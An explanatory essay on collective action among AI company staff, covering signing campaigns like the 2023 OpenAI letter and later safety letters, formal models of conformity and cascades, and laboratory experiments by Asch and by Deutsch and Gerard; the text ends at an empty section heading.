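# Collective action and social pressure among researchers in disputes at AI companies

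## Why technical staff sign letters, and what a signature can mean

Engineers and researchers at artificial intelligence (AI) companies now fairly often write open letters objecting to company decisions, ask colleagues to sign them, and send them to management or the press. News reports on these letters usually lead with the number of signatures.

The share of staff who sign these letters varies widely. On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023) reports that by the end of the following Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors reversed the decision and resigned. Staff letters on military or safety matters usually draw a much smaller share. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield,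 2020) records that about 3,000 Google employees signed a 2018 letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program. Google's parent company then had more than 80,000 staff. *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (Paoli, 2025) reports a little over a thousand signatures on a warning that Amazon's AI would damage democracy, jobs and the climate. That is well under one percent of Amazon's office workers alone.

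The gap may exist because OpenAI's staff agreed with each other and Google's did not, but the cases also differ in other ways. In a company of 770 people, everyone hears about the letter within hours, while many Google employees may never have seen the one about Maven. OpenAI's signers were defending a boss who might come back, while Google's were opposing bosses who had no plans to leave. Large turnouts also happen when there is no chief executive to rescue. Belfield counts 20,000 employees and contractors in the Google walkout over sexual harassment in November 2018. Choosing among these explanations requires evidence beyond the totals.

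### What a signing campaign consists of

A signing campaign is an organized effort to collect colleagues' signatures on a letter, petition or statement during a dispute. How broadly the text is worded largely determines who can sign it. OpenAI's staff told their directors that the board lacked the competence to oversee the company, and nobody could sign that and stay on good terms with the board. By contrast, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, called on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development if necessary. Signing it was hardly an act of defiance, since Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it as companies, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

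A letter's organizers may not work at the company it addresses. In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging both companies to refuse Pentagon demands concerning mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that the organizers described themselves as unaffiliated with any AI company or political group. Organizers also decide whom to ask first. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, privately gathered hundreds of expert signatures for its 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, weeks before the public saw the text, so the signatories readers saw on the first day were people the organizers had recruited by email.

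A signature is named if readers can see who signed, and anonymous if the organizers withhold the name. Either kind is verified if the organizers have checked that the signer works where they say. All the signatures on the February 2026 letter were verified, and about half the signers gave their names, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The Amazon signers were all anonymous.

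Most campaigns also publish a running count. McKay updated *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* through the Monday of the crisis, reporting more than 650 signatures at 11:45 a.m., more than 700 at 2:11 p.m. and more than 737 at 6:58 p.m. The count can differ from the number of names listed. Silicon Republic (2023) found 599 names on the published letter when about 700 people had signed, so for a while a missing name was weak evidence that someone hadn't signed.

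Finally, a letter makes a demand, sometimes with a threat, and there is some time pressure. The deadline often comes from outside events rather than the letter itself. The February 2026 campaign ran while the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI, and a signature added after those talks ended would have had much less influence. A written threat to quit creates a risk for the signer as well as the employer, since the signer may have to follow through.

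Public displays of support, such as a repeated slogan or emoji, often accompany a letter. During the OpenAI crisis, several employees, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, posted the same sentence, "OpenAI is nothing without its people." Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) quoted it alongside the count of signatories. Posting a slogan takes seconds and commits the poster to no particular demand, but followers and colleagues see it at once.

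### Leverage and exposure

Belfield attributes AI researchers' influence to their bargaining power, meaning their ability to hurt the other side by refusing to agree, and to withstand the harm that refusing does to them. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, and a company cannot carry on with only a few staff. Researchers can also leave. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of tech workers in general. In November 2023 leaving was unusually easy because the letter's signers could name the company they would go to.

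This leverage depends on researchers being scarce. In 2020, Belfield asked whether a growing supply of graduates would weaken it. Automation is now a bigger reason to question whether it will last. *Pacing the Frontier* says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they are right, a threat by researchers to walk out should worry management less than it did in 2023.

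The same people have a lot to lose, including their equity. Sherwood News noted that, given OpenAI's commercial prospects, its employees' stakes in the company stood to be worth millions of dollars. Equity gives staff a reason to fight anything that might sink the company, but also a reason not to anger whoever controls the shares. Immigration status can also be at stake. Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Future of Tech Labor* that the H-1B visa, on which many foreign engineers work in the United States, ties the holder to an employer and so makes it harder to change jobs or speak out. They also describe retaliation against organizers in the technology industry as increasingly common. Non-disclosure agreements can keep people quiet even after they leave, and few AI researchers have a union.

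Professional circles are small, too. Belfield treats this as a strength, since researchers who attend the same conferences share norms and can organize quickly. But it surely also creates pressure. Someone who declines to sign a colleague's letter may later have that colleague reviewing their paper or sitting on a hiring panel at the only other company that does the same work.

### Four reasons to sign

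The simplest reason to sign a letter is agreement with it, though that agreement can be loose. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that almost none of the early signers interviewed about the pause letter had much hope of a six-month pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signer had not read the whole text. The signers thought the letter would help get developers, regulators or the public to pay attention. Most of them had no boss or teammate waiting to see whether they would sign, so social pressure isn't needed to explain why they signed a letter they only loosely agreed with. Agreement can also be self-interested. An OpenAI employee who wanted Altman back to protect the value of her shares did agree with the demand.

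Some people also decline to sign a letter even though they agree with its main demand. Leopold Aschenbrenner was a safety researcher at OpenAI when employees were signing the letter that called for the board to resign. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that he thought it was probably appropriate for the board to resign, but that he did not sign, in part because the letter didn't include a call for an independent board. A reader of the list of signatories could have mistaken him for a supporter of the directors.

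A person may also sign because other people's choices look like evidence of what is right, which is called informational influence. Suppose an engineer has no idea why the board fired the chief executive. She sees that the chief technology officer and several hundred colleagues have signed, including some who work closely with the board, and concludes that they must know something. That inference is sensible if those colleagues judged for themselves, but if most of them reasoned as she did, the signatures are much weaker evidence than they appear. A run of decisions in which each person acts largely because earlier people did is called a cascade.

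Normative influence means following others to gain approval or avoid disapproval, and it can affect someone who has learned nothing new about the dispute. For example, an engineer might sign a letter soon after his manager sends him the link, asks whether he has seen it, and mentions that the rest of the team has signed. If he privately thinks the letter is wrong, he has engaged in preference falsification, which is publicly expressing a view one does not hold because of expected social rewards or penalties. If he has no opinion and only wants to avoid friction, his signature is uninformative but not really false.

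Preference falsification can lower a letter's signature count as well as raise it. An employee who dislikes a military contract but praises it in a meeting because her director is in the room is also falsifying her preferences. When many people do this, or merely keep quiet, the result can be pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a view but believe that most others accept it. On a team of ten, each person might think the launch schedule leaves too little time for safety testing, see nine colleagues raising no objection, and conclude that they are all comfortable with it. So a letter signed by three percent of the staff might reflect the views of three percent, or of a majority who don't know that most of their colleagues agree with them.

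The remaining reason is the need to act together. Some actions work only if enough people join, so each person waits for proof that others will, which is called an assurance problem. A researcher who threatens to resign alone loses a job, but the company may be left with nothing to manage if seven hundred make the threat together. Each person has a threshold, the number or share of others who must act first. It helps if people have common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. The organizers of the February 2026 letter based their appeal on this, accusing the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, similarly wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge"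 about a possible need for coordination.

Assurance is easy to confuse with conformity because in both cases people sign late, after looking at the count, and observers can't tell from a signature which one led to it. Someone who needed assurance already agreed with the letter and was waiting until it was safe or useful to act. Someone moved by informational influence has changed her mind, while someone moved by normative influence may still disagree.

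The design of a campaign can help show why people signed. Withholding names from colleagues and managers should weaken the fear of disapproval without changing whether people agree with the letter. Hiding the number of signatures leaves people much less to infer from others' choices, but it also removes the assurance that cautious supporters need. Real campaigns rarely change just one of these features, which is a large part of why observers still argue over what the OpenAI signatures meant.

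### Two kinds of dissenter

A dissenter here is an employee who openly disagrees with management, with most colleagues, or with both. News coverage tends to portray dissent as disagreement with management. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described a letter published in June 2024 by eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind, which stated that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about risk. The thirteen signatories had no documented support from a majority of their colleagues, but they were not opposing a campaign by those colleagues either.

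When nearly everyone else has signed a letter, not signing can amount to dissent. The signers stand out when 3,000 people out of 80,000 have signed, but when 747 out of 770 have, the other 23 stand out, and anyone with the full list of names and a staff directory can identify them. An employee who didn't sign on Monday morning because she was undecided could have taken a public position by that evening simply by still not having signed.

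Safety staff have faced pressure to sign letters and have also come into conflict with management. Aschenbrenner experienced both within about a year. By his account, he declined to sign the 2023 letter "despite pressure to do so". He had also fallen out with management over a memo on weak security, which he shared with board members. Before OpenAI fired him, he said, a lawyer asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company and what he had done during the board events. OpenAI told him that the memo was a major reason for the dismissal, and told employees that he had leaked information, which he disputes. The company did not respond to Transformer's article, *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. If his account of the questions is right, someone at the company considered his conduct during the campaign relevant to a later dispute about security.

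A person's position can also shift from one campaign to the next. Aschenbrenner named Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's team working on the control of future AI systems, among the senior people who did not sign in 2023. Leike, now at Anthropic, has signed *Pacing the Frontier*. In October 2026, a week after OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni from its safety staff, they protested to the company's oversight committees in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Wang had coined the term "pacing", by their account, and 394 OpenAI employees had signed the statement that popularized it. The company also endorsed the cause they had been working on, but within months they were in open conflict with management.

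They complained mainly that their remaining colleagues had become afraid to speak. A chilling effect occurs when people stay silent because they see or expect that those who speak up are punished. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier, used that phrase to Fortune (2024) about employees trying to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. The three dismissed employees closed their letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a slogan staff first posted in November 2023 to bring back the chief executive whose management the letter criticized.

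### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models of signing give each person a rule, such as a threshold, and work out what follows. They can show that very different sets of private opinions would produce the same number of signatures, but not which set existed at a particular company. Laboratory experiments are better at identifying causes, because an experimenter can vary only what participants see of other people's choices and measure how much their answers change. However, the participants are usually strangers with little at stake, and none of them risks a visa or a million dollars of equity. Field studies of petitions, protests and ballots examine choices with real stakes, and the most useful ones compare what people do in public with what they do in secret. How well the results apply to an AI lab is a matter of judgment.

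Case records (the letters, news reports and participants' later accounts) show who had signed by when and what others could see at the time. They are weak evidence of motive, and the fullest accounts often come from people who lost their jobs and have a case to make.

Researchers can ask about motives directly in surveys and interviews, but who responds can skew the results. Struckman and Kupiec sent 143 emails and heard from 37 people, all of them signers. Sum and colleagues interviewed 44 labor organizers, some recruited through an organizers' chat channel. Three of that study's four researchers had themselves been heavily involved in union campaigns. Neither study was designed to find employees who read a colleague's letter, disagreed with it and did not sign.

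## Models of how signatures spread

In each of the five models below, whether a person signs depends on what colleagues have done or seem likely to do. The models differ on why. In two, people sign because they fear disapproval. In two others, people end up signing together without feeling any pressure. The simplest model leaves the reason unspecified.

### Thresholds

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people milling around a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99 with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

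If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, one person breaks a window, nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends. Granovetter noted that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share who have joined by time t. Then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and joining stops at the first share where F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this rule to a crowd whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. About six people riot if the standard deviation is a little under 12.2, but nearly all of them do if it is a little over. The average threshold is the same in both cases, but the wider spread puts just enough people at the low end to set off the rest.

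Chance also affects the outcome. Suppose a large city has the same even spread of thresholds, and crowds of 100 form at random. About half of those crowds will produce at most one rioter, usually because they include nobody with a threshold of 0. Similarly, two AI labs that hired from the same pool could have the same mix of opinions on average, yet a letter could spread widely at one while its author remained the only signer at the other.

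Granovetter also let friends count for more than strangers. Suppose an engineer will sign once half of her 100 colleagues have, and 48 have signed so far. Twenty of the 100 are her friends, and 15 of those friends have signed. If each friend counts double, the signers' weighted total is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so she signs.

A person's threshold is the point where the benefits of acting start to outweigh the drawbacks for her, so it reflects her circumstances as well as her opinions. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher strike thresholds than teachers with it. An engineer whose visa depends on her employer would probably also wait for more signatures than a citizen who agrees with the letter just as much, so signing late is poor evidence that someone only weakly supports it.

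The model predicts that if everyone has seen the latest count and nobody new has signed, the letter will stay stuck until something outside it changes people's thresholds. If organizers showed different offices different starting counts, the final totals should jump suddenly at some starting counts instead of rising steadily. To test the model, researchers have to measure thresholds before the campaign, because if they infer them afterwards from the order in which people signed, the model will fit any order.

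### Informational cascades

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) assumed that people only want to make the right choice, and that they neither enjoy conforming nor get punished for not conforming. People decide one at a time. Each person has some private information and can see what everyone before them chose, but not what information they had.

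Suppose employees want to sign a letter only if their board was wrong to fire the chief executive, and initially think there is a 50% chance that it was. Each employee has private information that is correct with probability 2/3. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin to decide. Suppose the board was in fact wrong.

The first employee has only her own information, so she signs with probability 2/3. If the second employee's information agrees with her choice, he does the same as she did. If it disagrees, the two pieces of information cancel out and he tosses a coin. That gives three possible results after two people:

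- Both sign, with probability 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9.
- Both decline, with probability 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9.
- One signs and one declines, with the remaining probability of 2/9.

If both signed, the third employee will sign too, even if her own information favors declining. The first signature cancels out her information, and the second makes signing the better choice, because the second employee is more likely to have signed on favorable information than on a coin toss. Even with her contrary information, the third employee should think signing is right with probability 5/9. Since she would have signed whatever she knew, the fourth employee learns nothing from her signature. He faces the same choice that she did and also signs, as does everyone after him. By the same reasoning, if the first two declined, everyone after them declines too.

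If the first two split, their information cancels out and the third employee is in the same position as the first. So the probability W that the group settles on the wrong choice satisfies W = 2/9 + 2/9 × W, which gives W = 2/7 and a probability of 5/7 that it settles on the right one.

With these numbers, 700 employees signing in sequence are wrong 29% of the time, slightly less often than one employee deciding alone, who would be wrong 33% of the time. Three employees who voted secretly and went with the majority would be wrong only 26% of the time. Cascades also start quickly. The chance that none has begun after ten people is about one in 1,800.

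A cascade is fragile because it rests on what a couple of early people knew. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that a public fact less informative than one person's private information can be enough to make people use their own judgment again, even after millions have followed the crowd. Conformity enforced by punishment, by contrast, becomes harder to break as more people join. One test would be to see what happens when a board releases a modest but credible piece of evidence halfway through a campaign. Signing among the undecided should change sharply if they were inferring the facts from colleagues' choices, but much less if they were afraid of those colleagues.

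The order of signing also matters. If the best-informed person signs first, everyone copies her, and the group knows no more than she did. Bikhchandani and colleagues found that later people do better if the first person knows slightly less than the rest, because the second person then relies on his own information. They also pointed out that a group may decide better if early choices stay hidden until several people have chosen. A letter's organizers should therefore ask senior people to sign last if they want the count to be good evidence, and first if they want it to be large.

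People in this model see refusals as well as acceptances, and a running tally of the difference between the two is all they need. A signing campaign counts only signatures, which probably inflates apparent support. Three hundred signatures indicate broader agreement if 20 people have read the letter and declined than if 400 have. An employee who assumes that everyone missing from the list just hasn't got round to signing will overestimate how many of her colleagues agree.

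Watching others can also pool information efficiently, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) noted in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of three decades of research. Part of the problem in the simple model is that the choice is all or nothing. The 1992 paper cites a proof that people generally reach the right answer when they can choose from a continuous range of actions. Colleagues who explain how sure they are, and why, share far more information than their signatures alone would.

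### Preference falsification

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) tried to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised nearly everyone, including their leaders. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled, a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability. Kuran argued that many Iranians had disliked the government for some time but had hidden it, so neither the CIA nor their neighbors knew how many people felt that way.

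In a later book, Kuran distinguished three kinds of utility, or personal benefit. Rasmusen (1998) illustrates them with a person choosing a position on a scale from 0 to 100. Her intrinsic utility depends on what the group does, and is highest if it picks the policy she wants, for example 30. Her expressive utility comes from being true to herself, and is highest if she says 30. Her reputational utility depends on how others react to what she says, and might be highest if she says 90.

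One voice in a large group hardly affects the outcome, so the 1989 model leaves intrinsic utility out of the decision about what to say. In the model, people then weigh reputation against integrity, and the reputational reward for taking a side grows with the number of people on it. For example, suppose an engineer opposes a letter and would lose 4 units of self-respect by signing it. Her colleagues' approval is worth 3 units when half of them have signed and 6 when nearly all of them have. She refuses when half have signed and signs when nearly all have, without changing her opinion of the letter.

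Public opinion can flip suddenly for the same reason. In one of Kuran's examples, everyone publicly supports the government. If people come to expect the opposition to have some public support, but less than 20%, the few who might have spoken up stay quiet and support falls back to zero. If they expect more than 20%, the government's strongest opponents speak up, which makes it safer for milder opponents to do so, and this continues until everyone publicly backs the opposition, even though nobody's private opinion has changed. In another example, a fifth of the population wants complete change but nobody says so, because discontent alone doesn't make it safe to go first. Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that such explosions surprise us because we don't know what event will set them off.

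The new consensus can be as misleading as the old one, since people who privately preferred the old government now pretend to support the new one. Pretending is hardest for those with the strongest convictions, so they hold out longest. By the same reasoning, when nearly everyone has signed a letter, the remaining non-signers should include its firmest opponents, and many milder opponents will already have signed.

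The clearest prediction is that a secret ballot held on the same day would show more support than the signatures while a letter against management is still unpopular, and less once nearly everyone has signed. The New Republic's *Private Truths, Public Lies*, a review of Kuran's book, points out that secret ballots exist to prevent preference falsification.

The model is too easy to apply after the fact without a ballot or similar evidence of people's private views. People who had been hiding their views could explain a sudden swing, but they may also have changed their minds.

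### Why people who disagree may recruit others

Kuran's theory explains why an engineer might sign a letter she dislikes, but it is harder to see why she would then message a colleague to ask why he hasn't signed. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) suggests that she does it to look sincere. Committed supporters tend to despise people who go along just to fit in, and people tend to overestimate how easily others can see through them. An easy way to seem like a true believer is to press someone else to comply, which the paper calls false enforcement.

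They tested the idea in a computer simulation of 1,000 people arranged on a grid, each with eight neighbors. Five were true believers in a norm and always followed it. The other 995 privately opposed it, with convictions that varied in strength but were all weaker than the believers'. An opponent starts to comply when the share of neighbors pressing for the norm, minus the share pressing against it, exceeds the strength of her conviction. She also starts pressing others if the difference exceeds her conviction by more than 0.125, which is equivalent to one of her eight neighbors. About a third of the opponents begin to enforce the norm when a net two neighbors press for it, about two-thirds when a net three do, and nearly all when a net four do.

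When the researchers put the five believers next to each other, the believers could pressure their immediate neighbors into enforcing the norm. Those neighbors pressured their own neighbors, and almost everyone ended up complying. The norm would then survive even if the believers stopped enforcing it. The norm did not spread when the researchers scattered the five at random. It also did not spread when everyone could see everyone else, unless believers made up about a third of the population. Adding a few opponents as stubborn as the believers did not stop the spread.

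Replacing more than about 1% of local ties with random ones, which link distant parts of the network, made false enforcement spread less, and replacing more than 10% stopped it from spreading at all. People with contacts elsewhere in the network have fewer neighbors in common, so any one group puts less pressure on them. They also see more accurately how few people support the norm.

So five enthusiasts on one research team might get signatures to spread when five enthusiasts on five different teams could not. The model also predicts that pressure to sign will be stronger in closed team chats than in a channel the whole company reads, and that some of the most active recruiters will be people whose loyalty is in doubt, such as late signers or friends of the board. A researcher could check this by asking signers confidentially what they thought of the letter and how many colleagues they had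 approached. If only those who liked the letter had recruited others, that would be evidence against the theory.

In one version of the simulation, the norm collapsed because people who enforced it for long enough came to believe in it. They no longer needed to prove their sincerity, so they stopped pressing others, and people who had complied only under pressure went back to doing as they liked.

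Applying these models to a real company requires caution. Centola and colleagues conceded that it may be nearly impossible to show that supporters of a real norm are pretending. They also knew of no study that clearly favored real pressure over the rival explanations that people wrongly believe others are right or fear a punishment nobody would carry out. Willer and two coauthors (2009) have since tested false enforcement in the laboratory. Centola and colleagues also cite a study of vegetarian housing cooperatives in which close ties made people better informed about what others really did, because members admitted their lapses to friends. An employee may feel the most pressure to sign in a close-knit research team, but that team may also be the only place where she can say she doesn't want to.

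### The assurance problem and common knowledge

Suppose a group of researchers is considering a walkout. Each person who joins gains 5 if it succeeds and loses 10 if it fails. Anyone who stays at work gets 0 either way. If a researcher thinks the chance of success is q, joining is worth 5q − 10(1 − q) to her, which is more than zero only if q is more than 2/3.

At a 60% chance of success, joining has an expected value of −1, so she should stay at work. If another hundred colleagues commit to the walkout and she raises her estimate to 80%, the expected value rises to 2. Her view of the dispute hasn't changed, and nobody has pressured her, so following others here is rational coordination, not conformity. The same group could all walk out or all stay at work, and either way each person would be acting sensibly given what the others were doing.

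The assumption that people who stay at work get 0 is important. If a successful walkout brings back a popular chief executive, those who stayed at work benefit too. A researcher who stayed then gains 5 if the walkout succeeds and loses nothing if it fails, so joining is worth it only if it raises the chance of success enough. In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) separates this free rider problem from the assurance problem. Many letters probably involve both. Assurance is a better explanation when only those who take part benefit, such as when another company offers a job to everyone who leaves.

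In an assurance problem, people need to know that others have received the same message. Chwe compares visible and blind copying in email. If an organizer emails 300 people a call to walk out and leaves the addresses visible, each of them knows who else has received it. If she uses blind copy, none of them knows how many others have. A cautious person has much less reason to join in the second case, although she knows just as much about the dispute. CASBS, a research center at Stanford, describes a field experiment that found something similar with attitudes. A soap opera about violence against women had no significant effect on people who heard it alone on a CD player, but it did have an effect when it was played over a village loudspeaker or at a community meeting, where listeners knew that others were hearing it too.

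Whether people act can depend as much on who knows whom as on how many are willing. University of Illinois lecture slides on Chwe's work give an example with four people, each of whom will act only if at least three of the four do. Each person knows the thresholds of only the people they are connected to. If the four are connected in a square, each person knows two others. Ana knows that she, Ben and Dev are willing, which makes three. But Ben doesn't know Dev, and as far as Ana can tell, Ben's other contact might be someone who would never join. She can't count on Ben to act, so she doesn't act, and the others reason in the same way. If instead three of them are connected in a triangle, with the fourth connected to just one of them, the three in the triangle all know that the others are willing and that the others know it, so they act and the fourth doesn't.

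This weakens one of Granovetter's conclusions. His riot stopped because two people had a threshold of 2 and neither would join before the other. If they knew each other's thresholds, they could agree to join together. With the person who broke the window, that would make three rioters, enough for the person with threshold 3, and the rest would follow as before. Similarly, a stalled letter may need only one private conversation to start gaining signatures again. Chwe (1996) argued that bandwagon models overstate how fragile collective action is, and found that small groups whose members all know each other can supply the common knowledge it needs.

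The assurance model differs from models of pressure and copying in how it predicts people will respond when signatures are hidden. Suppose organizers promise to keep the letter, the names and the count hidden until 500 people have signed, and to delete everything if they never get that many. This removes most of the risk of going first, so people who agree with the letter but don't want to be among the few who sign should sign more readily. People who sign because colleagues are watching, or because they take the count as evidence, should sign less.

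### Working back from signatures to support

Suppose 95% of a company's staff sign a letter. To estimate how many of them support it, we need to know how often supporters sign and how often opponents do. If the share of supporters is s, supporters sign at rate a, and opponents sign at rate b, then the share who sign is

s × a + (1 − s) × b,

and so s = (share who sign − b) / (a − b).

Suppose 95% of staff sign a letter, and supporters sign 99% of the time. If opponents sign 20% of the time, true support is 0.75 / 0.79, or about 95%, so the count is an excellent guide. If pressure is strong enough that opponents sign 80% of the time, true support is 0.15 / 0.19, or about 79%. That is still a large majority, but the share who oppose the letter is about four times as large. If opponents sign 94% of the time, support is only 20%. A 95% signing rate therefore doesn't by itself prove that even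 half the staff agree, though support would be under half only if opponents signed more than 91% of the time.

Interviewing the people who didn't sign would reveal little about how often opponents sign. In a company of 1,000, there would be 50 non-signers. If opponents sign 80% of the time, about 42 of the 50 are opponents and 8 are supporters who never got round to signing. If opponents sign 20% of the time, the figures are about 41 and 9. The number of opponents who signed differs far more, at about 168 in the first case and 10 in the second. A researcher would therefore have to ask signers what they really thought, in a way that made it safe for them to answer.

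Under the same formula, a small share of signers is consistent with either low or high support. Suppose 4% of staff sign, all of them supporters. Support is 8% if half of all supporters signed, and 80% if only one in 20 did because the rest were afraid or never saw the letter.

Even a perfect estimate of support would not show why people signed. Kuran points out in *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) that a person who joins a riot reveals that she would rather join than not, but not that she wants a different government.

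### What each model predicts

Several of these models can explain the same final count of signatures. If 95% of staff sign, they may have had closely spaced thresholds, copied two early signers, hidden their doubts, pressured each other to sign, or waited until a joint threat looked likely to work. Different explanations could also apply to different people at the same company. Telling the explanations apart requires knowing who signed when, what each person could see at the time, and ideally how the same people would have voted in secret.

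A change in a campaign's design can also help to distinguish between the models. The table shows what each model implies for a change in each of five campaign features, assuming the others stay the same. The entries are inferences, since none of the models is specifically about staff letters.

| Feature | Thresholds | Informational cascade | Preference falsification | False enforcement | Assurance |
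|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible names | Friends' names count for more than strangers' | Names matter if the signers seem well informed | Supporters hold back while the letter is unpopular; opponents sign once it is popular | More signatures, since teammates can spot and press holdouts | More signatures if the names show that key people will take part |
| Live count | Signing comes in waves and stalls at gaps | Early signatures sway people; later ones add little | A rush once the letter seems popular enough | A low company-wide count early on weakens pressure within teams | A jump when success starts to look likely enough |
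| Leaders signing first | A small effect unless people give leaders extra weight | Others copy them if they seem to know more | More signatures from people who want the leaders' approval | A large effect if leaders press their own teams; otherwise small | More signatures, since success looks more likely |
| Anonymity, with a verified count | More signatures from people who feared punishment | Little change | The total moves closer to private opinion | Fewer signatures, since nobody can check who has signed | Less risk for signers, but a weaker threat to quit |
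| Deadline | May cut off a slow chain of signing | Less copying if many people must decide at once | Undecided people sign to avoid looking like opponents | Fewer signatures if pressure has no time to spread between teams | Helps people act together; signing bunches near the end |

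## Laboratory experiments on conformity and dissent

To estimate support from a signature count, we need to know how often people sign letters they disagree with. Laboratory experiments can measure something similar by putting a person who can see the right answer into a group that gives the wrong one, and counting how often that person gives the wrong answer too.

### Asch's line judgments

In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), the psychologist Solomon Asch described the best-known laboratory experiment on conformity. Seven to nine male college students sat in a classroom and matched a line on one card with one of three lines on another, calling out their answers in turn. All but one of them were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer. The real participant sat near the end, so he heard almost everyone else's answer before giving his own. The wrong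 lines were off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. People judging alone almost never chose them, but the 123 real participants gave wrong answers 36.8% of the time.

Individuals varied a great deal. Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, reported that 29 of the 123 participants, about a quarter, never went along with the group, while six did so every time. Only 17% gave in the first time the group was wrong, but 76% did so at least once in the 12 rounds. The 76% figure may be more relevant to letters, because an employee who turns down two colleagues and gives in to a third has still signed.

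Asch interviewed each participant afterwards. Some had decided the group must be right, which is informational influence. Others thought something was wrong with them and wanted to hide it. Several suspected that the rest of the group was just copying the first person to answer, but went along anyway. Some who held out also came to believe the group was right, but felt obliged to report what they saw. Everyone who had given in underestimated how often they had done it, which is a reason to be cautious when signers of a letter say that pressure played little part.

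The size of the group mattered only up to a point. Participants facing one opponent were wrong 3.6% of the time. This rose to 13.6% with two opponents and 31.8% with three, but was 31.2% with 15. Later researchers have disputed whether pressure levels off at three. If it does, an employee whose three closest teammates have signed may feel about as much pressure as she ever will, however many others at the company sign.

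In Asch's experiments, participants made only a quarter as many errors when one other person gave correct answers. Asch then tried a dissenter who was even more wrong than the majority, and errors fell to 9%. So breaking the group's unanimity reduced errors even when the dissenter was wrong and disagreed with the participant.

An ally no longer helped participants resist the majority once he joined it. In one version, he answered correctly for six rounds and then switched to the majority's answers, and participants then went along about as often as if they had never had an ally. When he instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean, errors rose less. By analogy, a colleague who at first refuses to sign but later does may leave the remaining holdouts no better off than if he had signed at once.

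### Separating trust in the group from fear of it

Asch's design could not show whether participants went along to fit in or because they thought the others were right. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard called the first normative influence and the second informational influence, and tried to separate them. They gave 101 New York University students Asch's task, with three other people opposing each student. Some students sat face to face with the others. The rest sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, believing that the lights on their panels showed other people's answers. In some versions, participants wrote down their own answer before seeing anyone else's.

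The table shows the average number of times participants followed the group's wrong answer, out of 24 chances. Each row is based on 11 to 15 people.

| Condition | Errors out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.1 |
| Anonymous | 5.9 |
| Anonymous, after writing an answer on a pad and later erasing it | 3.9 |
| Anonymous, after writing an answer on unsigned paper | 1.4 |
| Anonymous, after writing an answer on signed paper for the experimenter | 1.4 |
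| Anonymous, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.5 |

In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, anonymity reduced errors by only about a sixth. They took the remaining errors as a sign that people were using each other's answers as evidence. However, some participants hadn't realized that nobody could identify them, and anonymity would probably have reduced errors more if they had.

Participants conformed much less when they wrote down their own answers before hearing anyone else's. A company that wants to know what its staff think of a dispute could ask them to write down their views before showing them who has signed. But signing is also a commitment, and someone who signs on the first morning may find it harder to change her mind when new facts come out.

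Deutsch and Gerard promised Broadway tickets to every member of the five groups, out of twenty, that made the fewest errors. Participants had a good reason to say what they saw, since each wrong answer hurt their group's chances, but they made twice as many errors as the comparison group. Seven of the 15 mentioned feeling an obligation to the others, which nobody in the comparison group did. Employees who share equity and a mission have more in common with these groups than with unconnected students. If the result carries over, they may go along with each other even when speaking up would serve them all better.

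### Replications, payment and political opinions

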